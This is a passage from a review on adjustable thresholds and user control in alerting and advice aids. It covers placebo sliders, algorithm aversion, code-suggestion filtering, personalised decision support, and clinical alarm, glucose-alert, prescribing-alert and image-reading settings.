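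The slider made people feel more in control. In a preliminary study with usable data from 116 participants, those who saw the slider rated their control over the assistant at 5.62 out of 7, compared with 4.67 for those who did not. Of those who saw it, 87 per cent moved it.

But the slider apparently had no effect on the assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues don't say so outright, but according to their description of the main study, everyone then worked with the version the researchers had randomly assigned to them. Someone who asked for more detections could therefore have got the assistant that missed 8 of the 13 requests. Any benefit of the slider must have come from the feeling of control or from what people learned from its labels, not from a better mix of errors.

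A benefit appeared only in the version with many misses. Over the study, acceptance fell by 0.81 points in the baseline group but by only 0.17 points among people who had seen the slider. In the version with many false alarms, which was closer to what people had expected, none of the three methods made a significant difference. The methods also didn't make people faster or more accurate at the task.

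The evidence that control was responsible is thin. The difference of 0.64 points comes from 23 people in the baseline group and 18 who saw only the slider. The researchers excluded everyone who saw a combination, because those groups had started with different levels of acceptance. They compared three methods with the baseline in two versions of the assistant, and the slider's p-value of about 0.015 wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

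The slider also showed people that the assistant would make mistakes, and what kinds. People who had seen the accuracy gauge, which gave them no control, lowered their acceptance by 0.29 points, and the gauge and the slider did not differ significantly. In the preliminary study, the gauge had made people feel slightly less in control. So the slider may have worked mainly by preparing people for errors, in which case an honest description of the assistant would work as well. An experimenter could test this by giving one group the slider and another group only a picture of it.

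### How strong is the effect of a placebo control?

Kocielnik and colleagues partly based their slider on earlier research on settings that don't work. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. Even when the slider only shuffled the posts, people who had it were about 1 point more satisfied on a 7-point scale than people who didn't.

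A larger study by a team that included some of the original researchers found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people, drawn from a random sample of American households, browse a feed for a minute. Some had a working slider, some had one that shuffled the posts, and some had none. Offering a setting raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the same 7-point scale, with a 96 per cent probability that the true gain is below 0.45.

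The average effect was small partly because only about 30 per cent of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, whether or not the slider worked. Those who didn't use it saw no benefit, so just knowing that a control existed doesn't seem to have helped. Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 123 regular Twitter users, about 60 per cent of whom used the sliders, and again found only a small effect.

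*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people and reaches a similar conclusion about choice in general. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. The experiments measured people's expectations about outcomes, not their willingness to use an aid, but the results make it less likely that a useless threshold setting would impress people for long.

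A feed differs from an alerting aid because people can't easily tell whether a post is "wrong", whereas they can see when an assistant misses most meeting requests. People may value control more when they can see something that needs correcting, which could explain why Kocielnik and colleagues found an effect only in the version that disappointed people. But visible errors also shorten the time a placebo slider can work, because people who see many errors will eventually notice that moving it changes nothing.

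An alert control that does nothing could also be dangerous. A nurse who believes she has made a monitor more sensitive has good reason to be reassured when it stays silent. If the setting has no effect, she relies on the monitor more than before, though it detects no more events.

### Control over forecasts

The best evidence that control makes people use an imperfect aid comes from research on forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 American school students had ranked on a mathematics test, given nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

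Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

In a second experiment with 816 people, the researchers varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent of those who could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. If people had wanted to adjust the forecasts to make them more accurate, the 2-percentile limit should have put many of them off. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that control itself appeals to people than anything in the studies of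 sliders.

People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, but only because more of them used it. In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers initially required everybody to use the model. Participants who could adjust its forecasts without limit then did significantly worse than those who had to accept them, while those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who had to accept them. The two groups that could make adjustments were equally satisfied, and more satisfied than the group that couldn't.

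Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for another 10 forecasts. More than 80 per cent in every group still chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30 per cent now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Control seems to have increased their respect for the model. Another possible explanation is that they had just seen the results of their own judgement, and the others had not.

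These results bear directly on disuse, because the participants decided whether to use the aid at all. They apply less directly to alerts. Someone who receives an alert can usually decide what to do about it, so an ordinary alerting aid already offers the freedom to overrule that increased use in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. A threshold setting adds a different kind of control, which is harder to use well because a user who raises the threshold never sees the alerts that the aid then withholds, whereas a forecaster sees every forecast before changing it.

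A forecast is also easier to adjust safely than an alert threshold. If a user can change a forecast by at most 2 percentiles, the change can make it at most 2 percentiles worse. A small change in a threshold leaves most cases as they were but can remove a few alerts entirely. A designer can still limit the average harm by restricting how far users can move the threshold. In the earlier factory example, where users lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, the best threshold was 1.43. If users could move it by a quarter of a standard deviation either way, their losses would rise by at most about 5 per cent. They would get about 1,330 alerts per 10,000 products at the high end of that range and 2,200 at the low end, a large enough difference for them to notice. The 2-percentile adjustment made people more willing to use the model, but nobody has tested whether such a narrow threshold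 range would make them as willing to use an alerting aid.

### More control than the right to overrule

An older experiment, mentioned earlier, comes closer to the situation of someone who receives alerts. In *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) let some users of a decision support system (DSS) choose the forecasting model and the look of the screen. For the others, the software chose the best model, and the researchers told them why that was an advantage. Both groups could overrule the system by dragging a point on a graph to change the final forecast. The users who were given these choices were more satisfied, but they chose a poor model in about half the cases and were slightly less accurate overall.

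The study suggests that control over how an aid works can please people who are already free to reject its advice. It also suggests that their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they have set it up, which fits the poor threshold choices in the factory experiments. But the more satisfied users didn't find the system noticeably more useful or easier to use. Users could also change both the model and the look of the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether they valued the choice of model or the cosmetic changes.

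Greater satisfaction doesn't necessarily lead to more use either. *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems* followed managers before, during and after the introduction of a system that some of them had helped design. Taking part had some effect on their attitudes but no measurable effect on how much they used the system, and it didn't improve their decisions. Helping to design a system is a looser form of control than adjusting a threshold, but the study followed people doing their own jobs, and for longer than Kocielnik and colleagues, who could only ask people after about ten minutes whether they would use the assistant if it were available.

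### Learning when to show a code suggestion

If people like control but often use it badly, the software could instead learn from their behaviour when to offer advice. An early example comes from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant whose August 2022 version suggested code in grey text whenever the programmer paused. The programmer could press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to reject it.

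Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when such an interruption is worthwhile. Let V be the time it takes to check a suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, W the time it takes to write the code without it, and E the time it takes to edit the suggestion after accepting it. If the programmer accepts with probability p, and a rejected suggestion leaves them to write the code as they would have anyway, showing it saves on average

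p × (W − E) − V − L

The software should therefore show the suggestion only if p is greater than

p* = (V + L) / (W − E)

Suppose that writing the code takes 30 seconds, editing the suggestion takes 10, and there is no wait. A programmer who needs 5 seconds to check the suggestion should see it if the chance of accepting it is above 25 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent for a programmer who needs 2 seconds and rises to 50 per cent for one who needs 10. Under the formula, users who check suggestions at different speeds should therefore have different thresholds.

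In practice, Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times. Their best model explained only 13 per cent of the variation in how long programmers spent checking suggestions. So they predicted only the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid suggestions for which it was very low. To save time, the software first checked the code and the programmer's recent behaviour, and didn't generate a suggestion if a rejection was already nearly certain, for instance because the programmer had just rejected 30 in a row. Otherwise it generated the suggestion and then decided whether to show it.

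The researchers tested this rule on records of 168,000 suggestions made to 535 programmers. It could have hidden 25 per cent of them, and programmers had rejected 95 per cent of those and accepted the other 5 per cent. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot. But a test on old records can't show whether programmers work faster with fewer suggestions, trust the remaining ones more or are less likely to switch the assistant off.

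The model apparently learned from all the programmers' records together, so it adapted to recent behaviour but did not model each person separately. It also had no information about what the programmer was doing. For a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers had reviewed recordings of their work and noted what they were doing or thinking at each point. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62 per cent of the time without these notes and 84 per cent with them. A rejection therefore often reflects what the programmer was busy with at the time rather than the quality of the suggestion.

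### What a system learns from rejections

Acceptance is easy to record, but it doesn't always reflect how much a suggestion helps. When Mozannar and colleagues used the chance of acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, the quality of the suggestions fell, and the method could favour fragments over complete pieces of code. A short fragment is presumably easier to accept because it contains less to object to, but it also saves less work.

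Alerts raise a more serious problem, because users may reject the ones they most need. Suppose an aid gives alerts about obvious events and subtle ones, and half of the alerts of each kind are real. The user rejects all the false alarms. She accepts 90 per cent of the real alerts about obvious events but only 30 per cent of those about subtle ones, because she can't see what the aid has detected. Overall, she accepts 45 per cent of alerts about obvious events and 15 per cent of those about subtle ones. A system that hides any alert with less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance will stop alerting her to subtle events, although those alerts are right just as often. For every 100 alerts it hides, she misses 15 that she would have acted on, about events she is unlikely to notice herself.

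Hiding alerts that people will reject anyway has some merit, because such alerts take up time and may make people less willing to listen to the next one. In this example, though, the better remedy would be to show the user what the aid has detected. A system that learns only from rejections cannot learn that showing this information would work better.

The mistake can also perpetuate itself, because once the software hides a kind of suggestion, the user can no longer accept it, and the records contain nothing that would correct the prediction. The software can't detect a change in the user's skill or workload unless it sometimes shows a suggestion it would normally hide.

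### Learning from right and wrong answers

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, avoid part of this problem by learning from whether the user's final answer is correct. For each new case, their system, Modiste, estimates how likely this particular user is to make a mistake with each form of support, such as no help, a model's prediction or the opinions of experts. It then offers the form with the lowest estimated error. If the only choice is whether to show advice, the rule is to show it when

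estimated error with advice < estimated error without advice

Modiste starts by estimating that the user has a 50 per cent chance of error with each form of support. Its more successful version then updates the estimate for each form to the share of errors the user made with it in the most similar earlier cases. Modiste also sometimes tries a form of support that it has little data on, so that it doesn't rule one out too early.

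In the example above, this rule would keep the alerts about subtle events, because they lead the user to a correct decision in 15 cases out of 100 that she would otherwise get wrong, and they never mislead her. But if she rejected all of them, her error rate would be the same with and without them, so even this system would have no basis for continuing to show them. It learns how useful the advice is given the user's current behavior, not how useful it could be if she took it more seriously.

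Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people. In one task, 30 participants identified animals in 100 small images. The researchers had corrupted some of the images so that the best form of support depended on the animal. The more successful version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than any other policy, including one derived from other people's results. However, each condition had only five participants, and the researchers measured accuracy over the last ten trials.

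In the other task, 50 participants answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy, with or without answers from text-davinci-003, a language model that is now several generations old. People with a personal policy did better than people without help, but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Most participants were better off with the model, so there was little to personalise. But the system learned to hide the model's answers to mathematics questions, its weak subject, from many of the participants who were good at mathematics.

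The difference between the tasks matches the researchers' simulations. Personal policies helped users who did better with one form of support on some cases and with another on others, but made no difference to users who did equally well with every form. As with collision warnings fitted to a driver's reaction time, measuring individuals is worthwhile only if they differ in ways that change what the aid should do. Better models may shrink those differences for advice of this kind, because they leave fewer questions on which a person does better without help.

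The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad and interruptions as harmless, so it would need to be changed before it could decide when to give an alert. Getting the feedback it needs is a bigger obstacle. Modiste received feedback after every trial on whether the user had been right, and the two answers it had to choose between were often both common. When events are rare, one user encounters far too few of them for the system to learn from, as explained earlier. Users reject many alerts in such a setting, so a designer will be tempted to have the system learn from those rejections instead.

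A compromise would be to pool records of outcomes from many users, and use them to establish how often each kind of alert is right and to limit what the system may hide. Within that limit, each user's own responses could determine when and how the system interrupts them. The system would also have to let through a small random sample of the alerts it would otherwise withhold, and somebody would have to check how those cases turned out.

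## Clinical studies: monitors, glucose sensors, prescribing alerts and image reading

In most of the laboratory and driving studies, the person who received the alert also bore the consequences of a wrong decision. In health care, these are often different people, and who fills each role varies among the four kinds of clinical aid discussed here. The best threshold for a bedside monitor also depends more on the patient's body than on the nurse's skill.

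| Aid | Who sets the threshold | Whom it is meant to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor | The nurse, starting from the hospital's default | The patient |
| Glucose sensor | The wearer, often with a clinician | The wearer |
| Prescribing alert | The hospital, a department, the prescriber or a model | All prescribers, one specialty or one person |
| Image-reading aid | The clinic, from settings that the manufacturer offers | The clinic's readers and patients |

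### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms that need no action become slower to respond, or stop responding. Clinicians call this alarm fatigue, and it covers both the cry-wolf effect and disuse. Hussain, Dewey and Weibel (2017), in *Reducing alarm fatigue*, describe an agitated patient in intensive care who kept pulling off the finger sensor that measures blood oxygen. An alarm sounded each time, and the staff stopped paying attention. When the patient's heart rate and breathing sped up and blood oxygen fell, alarms sounded for an hour and no one responded. The patient stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage.

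Better limits would not have prevented those early alarms, because the sensor was no longer on the patient's finger. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, distinguish such false alarms from "non-actionable" ones, which are true but clinically irrelevant. These are the nuisance alerts discussed in earlier sections. Fresh electrodes and well-placed sensors reduce false alarms, while wider limits, in effect a higher alerting threshold, mainly reduce nuisance alerts.

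*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that between 72 and 99 per cent of monitor alarms need no action. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of how alarms affect nurses. In one, 93 per cent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Others found that false alarms lowered nurses' trust in the equipment and often led them to turn alarms off.

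This is more direct evidence on trust and disuse than most laboratory experiments provide, though much of it comes from nurses' own reports. It shows that there is a problem, but it can't show whether adjustable limits solve it, because Bråberg and colleagues excluded studies mainly about managing alarms.

### How nurses change a monitor's limits

Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, examined a month of heart-rate alarms in five intensive care units at a Californian university hospital. The monitors' default limits were 50 and 130 beats per minute. Nurses could change these limits for each patient, and each monitor reset to the defaults when a new patient arrived.

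Nurses changed the limits for only 51 per cent of the 337 patients who had heart-rate alarms. They took a median of 17.9 hours to make the first change, although the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses recommends customising alarms within an hour of taking over a patient. The median adjustment was small, raising the upper limit by 5 beats per minute and lowering the lower limit by 1. Alarms did not become less frequent afterwards (a median of 0.46 per hour before the first change and 0.65 after, p = 0.57). For one patient, a nurse reduced the lower limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms, and the monitor gave another 41 over the next 2.6 hours, many of them for heart rates just below 48.

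The students in the factory experiment also moved thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. The nurses may have had better reasons for caution, at least with the lower limit. Fidler and colleagues point out that a fall of 5 beats can be crucial when the heart rate is already low, while a change of 20 beats may matter little when it is high.

The data may also understate how effective nurses were. If a nurse set good limits at admission and the patient then had no heart-rate alarms, the analysis left that patient out. Patients whose limits stayed at the default had a median of 4 alarms and stayed for one day, compared with 64 alarms and nearly four days for those whose limits changed, so nurses mostly left the limits alone when there was little to gain. If nurses changed limits because a patient was getting worse, alarms might have become much more frequent without the change.

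Better heart-rate limits could have removed at most about 6 per cent of the audible alarms. The five units had 381,560 audible alarms that month, of which 23,624 concerned heart rate.

An example from Fidler and colleagues shows why a patient's alarm limits may need more than widening. A patient arrives with an irregular heartbeat and a resting heart rate of 130 to 140. With the default upper limit, the monitor repeatedly sounds an alarm for a problem the staff already know about. The default lower limit of 50 doesn't help either, because successful treatment might bring the rate down to 90 without setting off an alarm. With limits of 100 and 150, the nurse would know when the treatment works and when the patient gets worse. No default could do this, because the useful limits depend on which changes the staff are watching for.

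### Prompting nurses to adjust limits

If nurses adjust limits late and timidly, software could remind them. Ruppel and colleagues tested Alarm Advisor, a Philips program, in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit. If a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times, or the patient had been outside the limit for more than 20 per cent of a 30-minute window, a message appeared on the monitor when somebody next pressed the silence button. The nurse could change the limit there or close the message, but the program never changed a limit by itself.

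The researchers counted alarms for two months before they installed the program, gave staff two months to get used to it, and then counted alarms for another two months.

| Alarms per hour of monitoring | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | 11.8% |
| Blood oxygen | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.3% |
| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | 15.9% |
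| All medium- and high-priority alarms | 6.47 | 6.29 | 2.8% |

All the reductions except that for blood oxygen were statistically significant, but the last row, which matters most to a nurse, shows a drop from 155 alarms per bed per day to about 151. The large reduction for arterial pressure applies only to patients with a pressure line in an artery. More patients had such lines in the second period, so arterial alarms per bed rose by a third.

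Nurses' opinions improved more than the counts did. The share who felt that alarms disturbed their workflow fell from 67 to 45 per cent. The share who had sometimes or often seen nobody respond to an alarm for a patient in urgent need fell from 44 to 25 per cent. But about half felt overwhelmed by alarms in both periods. Only 44 nurses answered the second survey, compared with 66 for the first, and 28 answered both.

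It is doubtful that the program caused these changes. About 70 per cent of nurses had rarely or never seen its message, and the share who said they often or always adjusted limits did not rise (70 per cent before, 66 after). The second period also fell in winter, when patients were sicker. Ruppel and colleagues suggest that sicker patients move less and so cause fewer false alarms, and that nurses may watch these patients' limits more closely. Philips trained the nurses, and at least one researcher worked for the company. A trial that installed the program on a random half of the monitors would have controlled for the season and the patients' condition.

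Ruppel and colleagues report no survey question about whether nurses trusted the monitor. They also didn't measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms, which should have improved if fewer nuisance alerts had made the remaining alarms more believable.

Other attempts to change nurses' habits have similar weaknesses. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that false alarms fell from 552 to 255 after 60 intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. True alarms rose from 141 to 262, which raised their share of all alarms from about 20 to 51 per cent. Wider limits can remove true alarms but can't add any, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps the patients or the quality of the sensor readings. That change may also explain part of the fall in false alarms.

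Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, placed a laminated checklist beneath each monitor in one Istanbul unit and used three other units as controls. After 15 days, nurses with the checklist answered medium-priority alarms in 30.1 seconds instead of 35.5, and their alarm fatigue had eased. The control units' results are hard to believe because their mean response time and its standard deviation (56.5 and 24.6 seconds) were exactly the same in both observations, as were several other figures. This would almost never happen on two separate days. The paper also gives two different sets of figures for how many nurses adjusted limits after the intervention, so it adds little to the evidence.

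Some researchers want the machine to propose the limits. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* describes a project called INALO, which aims to use artificial intelligence to suggest thresholds for each patient from monitoring data, alarm logs and medical records. Hussain and colleagues imagine monitors that show the reasoning behind limits and set them through back-and-forth with the nurse. Either approach could help with the small steps that Fidler and colleagues observed, because the nurse would judge a proposed number instead of having to find one.

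### Do limits fitted to the patient work better?

Fitting limits to patients does not reliably reduce alarms. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies. In one, Clemenson and Tellson adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15 per cent on a children's unit and cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43 per cent. In another, alarms increased after staff individualised the limits. It is also unclear how much the fitting contributed to the first result, because wider limits reduce alarms whether or not they suit the person, as with the collision warnings fitted to drivers.

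The Danish study *Triage specific patient monitoring greatly impacts the number of alarming events* used the recorded vital signs of 884 emergency patients to calculate how many alarms monitors would give with their preset limits and with limits based on the urgency of each patient's case. The urgency-based limits would have cut alarms from 70 to 22 in the most urgent group and from 1,433 to 450 in the next, but raised them from 1,844 to 5,661 among "not urgent" patients. Across all groups, they would have produced over a third more alarms.

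This runs against the formula for the best threshold, which sets a lower threshold where events are common. Very sick patients deteriorate more often, so by that formula they should get more alarms. The counterargument is that their readings are abnormal from the start, and an alarm that repeats this is useless. Which consideration should prevail depends on how well the wider limits still detect deterioration, which alarm counts alone don't measure.

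van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, did check alarms against events. They used recordings from 39 surgical patients who wore a patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. The patients had 18 complications during monitoring, such as pneumonia or a leaking surgical join. The researchers then simulated what other alarm rules would have done.

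| Rule | Complications with an alarm in the 24 hours before diagnosis | Alarms per patient per day | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard limits | 7 of 18 | 0.49 | 59% |
| Limits from the patient's own first 24 hours | 10 of 18 | 1.81 | 83% |
| Standard limits, but a longer delay before the alarm | 6 of 18 | 0.25 | 50% |

Personal limits gave early warning of three more complications, with roughly 70 additional alarms for each one. Whether that is too many depends on the ward. On a ward with 30 patients, alarms would rise from about 15 to 54 a day. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alarm, the checks would take 4.5 hours a day instead of about 1.25.

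Much of the increase comes from the rule itself, which set the limits so that 1 per cent of the patient's first-day readings lay above the upper limit and 1 per cent below the lower one. Even a patient who stays healthy will therefore keep producing readings outside the limits. The first day after surgery is also a poor baseline, because the operation disturbs the vital signs. A sick patient's normal range could also be set from abnormal readings.

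The best result came from combining higher limits after surgery, higher limits in the daytime and a longer delay, which gave early warning of 11 complications with only 0.59 alarms per patient per day. Each change reduced early detection when used alone, and van Rossum and colleagues can only suggest that this difference depends on the design of the algorithm. They also chose and judged the settings and combinations using the same 18 complications, so the result needs to be tested on new patients.

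A personal baseline may work better when staff are looking for one particular change. *Hospital Is Not the Home*, an article on monitoring patients remotely, describes a study of 28 people receiving CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that can set off a dangerous immune reaction. An alarm set at two standard deviations above each patient's baseline temperature detected signs of the reaction a median of 184 minutes earlier than standard care. A fixed temperature limit gained only 22 minutes and was not significantly more specific. This suggests that the personal limit did not give earlier warning simply by raising more false alarms, although 28 patients are too few to rule that out.

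Groups of patients may also need alerts that differ in both the limit and the delay before the alarm sounds. According to *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* (2026), a useful warning of heart complications in general medical patients was a blood oxygen level below 85 per cent for at least 150 minutes. In patients with chronic lung disease, it was below 79 per cent for at least 6 minutes. Both rules predicted complications only moderately well. A nurse who can change the limit but not the delay could not reproduce either one.

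Fewer alarms can still make the work easier. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that care providers' workload, measured by a standard questionnaire, was lower when alarm limits were customised to patients' conditions than when they were left at the manufacturer's defaults. Changing the defaults for a whole unit may not be enough, even with standard staff training. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reached this conclusion in a transplant and cardiac unit where staff switched off several heart-rhythm alarms and lowered the alarm volume, among other changes.

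### Checking what wider limits miss

A hospital can always reduce alarms if it ignores how many important ones it misses. *data driven pediatric alarm limits* notes that none of the earlier alarm-reduction studies it discusses formally checked whether the reduction also removed clinically important alarms. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes.

Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarm management in either period. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because such events are rare. With zero events among 659 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 220.

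Checking new limits against the vital signs recorded in emergencies is more efficient. *Inpatient-Derived Vital Sign Parameters Implementation* describes a children's unit that replaced its default limits with new ones derived from hospital data, which reduced alarms by 21 per cent. The staff then reviewed the heart and breathing rates recorded at the time of emergencies and found that every patient whose rates were outside the old limits was also outside the new ones.

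This method needs data only from emergencies, not from thousands of uneventful hours, so a hospital could apply it to limits that nurses choose for individual patients. But a reading taken during an emergency is a lenient test, because by then a patient's heart rate may be so abnormal that almost any limit would catch it. To find out whether the new limits reduce warning time, the staff would also have to compare when the alarm would first have sounded under each set of limits.

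### Glucose monitors: the wearer decides

People with diabetes can wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and alerts them when it is too low or too high. The same person sets the threshold, hears the alert and bears the consequences, which avoids the conflict of interest between nurse and patient. The wearer can also weigh a night of broken sleep against an hour of high glucose.

The setting affects how accurate the alerts are. *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring* reports figures for sensors worn on the arm by 308 adults. Doctors usually count glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low.

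| Low-glucose alert set at | Alerts that were true | Lows that the sensor detected |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mg/dL | 51% | 76% |
| 70 mg/dL | 87% | 89% |
| 90 mg/dL | 92% | 96% |

Both columns seem to improve as the alert comes earlier because each row uses a different event. Changing an ordinary threshold could not improve both. An alert at 55 counts as true here only if glucose really was that low, so a small sensor error is enough to make it false. When the researchers asked instead whether glucose was below 70, 91 per cent of the alerts at 55 were true. Someone who chooses 55 to be disturbed less will therefore seldom be woken needlessly, but will get no alert for about a quarter of the most dangerous lows.

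Clinicians disagree more about how to personalise glucose alerts than about whether to do it. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review on children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes, recommends individual thresholds that can vary with the time of day, exercise and illness, to keep families from switching alarms off or rejecting the technology. A clinician writing in *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* warns that people overreact or ignore the device if the limits are too narrow, and that wide limits let glucose drift because people usually act only once they have crossed the limit. This clinician narrows the range in steps.

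The same clinician notes that the benefits of these monitors appear mainly in people who use them more than 70 per cent of the time. If alarms make people take the sensor off, a setting that is slightly worse in theory but tolerable at night could do more good than the ideal one. But people may also keep wearing the sensor because it helps them, in which case persuading others to wear it more would achieve less than the figure suggests.

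### Why good settings and good glucose levels can go together

A company could easily compare its customers' alert settings with their glucose levels, but the comparison could mislead in either direction. Suppose that setting the low alert earlier cuts everyone's time in low glucose by a quarter. Among 100 people who can feel a low coming, the early alert reduces that time from 4 to 3 per cent. Among 100 who can't, it reduces it from 8 to 6 per cent. People who can't feel their lows have more reason to choose the early alert, and 80 of them do, compared with 20 of the others.

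The users of the early alert then spend on average

(20 × 3 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.4 per cent

of their time low, and the users of the late alert spend

(80 × 4 + 20 × 8) / 100 = 4.8 per cent.

The early alert looks harmful even though it helps everyone. This kind of selection is realistic, since *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance* mentions that clinicians in two important trials of glucose monitors personalised the alert thresholds because people differ in their risk of hypoglycemia and their ability to notice it.

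High-glucose alerts could produce the opposite illusion. A person who is above 180 mg/dL for half the day will find an alert at that level hard to bear and raise it to 250, while someone with steady glucose can leave it at 180 and rarely hear it. Narrow limits would then go with good control because good control makes them bearable. Clinicians strengthen this pattern when they narrow the range in steps as a patient improves. People who take great care over their diabetes may also choose narrow limits and eat more carefully.

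Trials of these devices can't show the effects of different alert settings unless they also control the settings. In *The Effect of Do-It-Yourself Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring on Glycemic Variables*, a randomised crossover trial, participants started with three recommended alerts and could change them as they or their clinicians preferred. The researchers could not independently measure how often anyone did so, so the trial can compare ways of monitoring but not alert settings. To compare settings, researchers could assign each wearer two or three safe ones in random order, for a few weeks each, and record glucose, silenced alerts and hours of wear.

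Wearers have one great advantage over nurses and drivers when they choose a threshold, because the sensor stores every reading. They can look back at how long their glucose was low without an alert, and so see both the drawbacks and the benefits of a higher threshold. An app could also replay the past month with each possible setting and show the result, such as "at 80 you would have had 22 alerts, 9 of them at night". This wouldn't reveal lows that the sensor failed to measure, or how the wearer would have responded to other alerts, but it would provide most of the information that people lacked in the factory experiments. With lows as frequent as in the example above, a month of readings would be enough.

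### Prescribing alerts: whose overrides count?

Prescribing software gives an alert when, for instance, a new drug may interact with one that the patient already takes. The doctor can override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Ruppel and colleagues mention frequent overriding as a common concern about such software, and feared that their own messages to nurses would add to the problem. (Only one of 43 nurses thought that alarm work had increased.)

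A hospital can filter prescribing alerts for all users, for a department or for each doctor. It can sort alerts by severity, so that only the most serious interrupt the doctor and the rest appear as unobtrusive notes. This sets one threshold for everyone and relies on experts to judge the harm. A department can turn off alerts that its specialists find pointless, such as a warning about a combination that kidney doctors prescribe every day and monitor with blood tests. This fits the threshold to the specialists' knowledge, but a temporary doctor without that knowledge won't see a warning they may need. Letting each doctor turn off alerts avoids this problem, but a doctor who dismisses a warning out of ignorance can then turn it off permanently.

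The fourth option is a model that hides alerts the doctor will probably override, like the rule for withholding code suggestions. It has the same weakness, because it learns what doctors do rather than what would be good for the patient.

A high override rate alone is a poor reason to remove an alert. Suppose doctors override 950 of 1,000 alerts about one drug interaction and spend 15 seconds on each alert, or about four hours in total. If just one of the 50 accepted alerts prevents a serious injury, those four hours are well spent. Another alert with the same override rate might only prevent duplicate orders that the pharmacy would have caught anyway. A model based only on override rates would treat the two alerts the same.

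The calculation leaves out how much 950 useless interruptions reduce the doctor's attention to other alerts, so the first alert still needs fixing. Hiding it is the wrong fix if the danger is concentrated in a few patients. For example, two drugs that both raise potassium are most dangerous for people with poor kidney function. Software that checked the latest kidney test before alerting could drop most of the useless warnings and keep the important ones. This would improve the aid's discriminability instead of moving its threshold.

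Hospitals that do turn alerts off could keep recording them silently, so that a pharmacist can check a sample for harm to patients.

### Operating points in image reading

Software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays also has a threshold, and radiologists call the resulting hit and false-alarm rates its operating point. Some products offer a choice of operating points. Gadala and colleagues mention a breast cancer detection aid that the American company Hologic sold in 2010 with nine combinations of settings. The settings balanced sensitivity against false marks separately for two signs of cancer, microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) and masses.

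Separate settings make sense because a clinic's readers might rarely overlook a mass but often miss microcalcifications. The clinic could then choose a sensitive setting for microcalcifications without cluttering images with marks for masses.

Gadala and colleagues describe a mammography study by Zheng and colleagues (2001), in which readers missed more possible cancers in unmarked areas when the software made more false marks. Readers sometimes did worse with a less reliable aid than with no aid. Marks seem to draw attention away from the rest of the image, so a lower threshold can cause misses even though it is meant to prevent them. The lower threshold helped on the cockpit display, but real events were far more common there than in screening mammograms.

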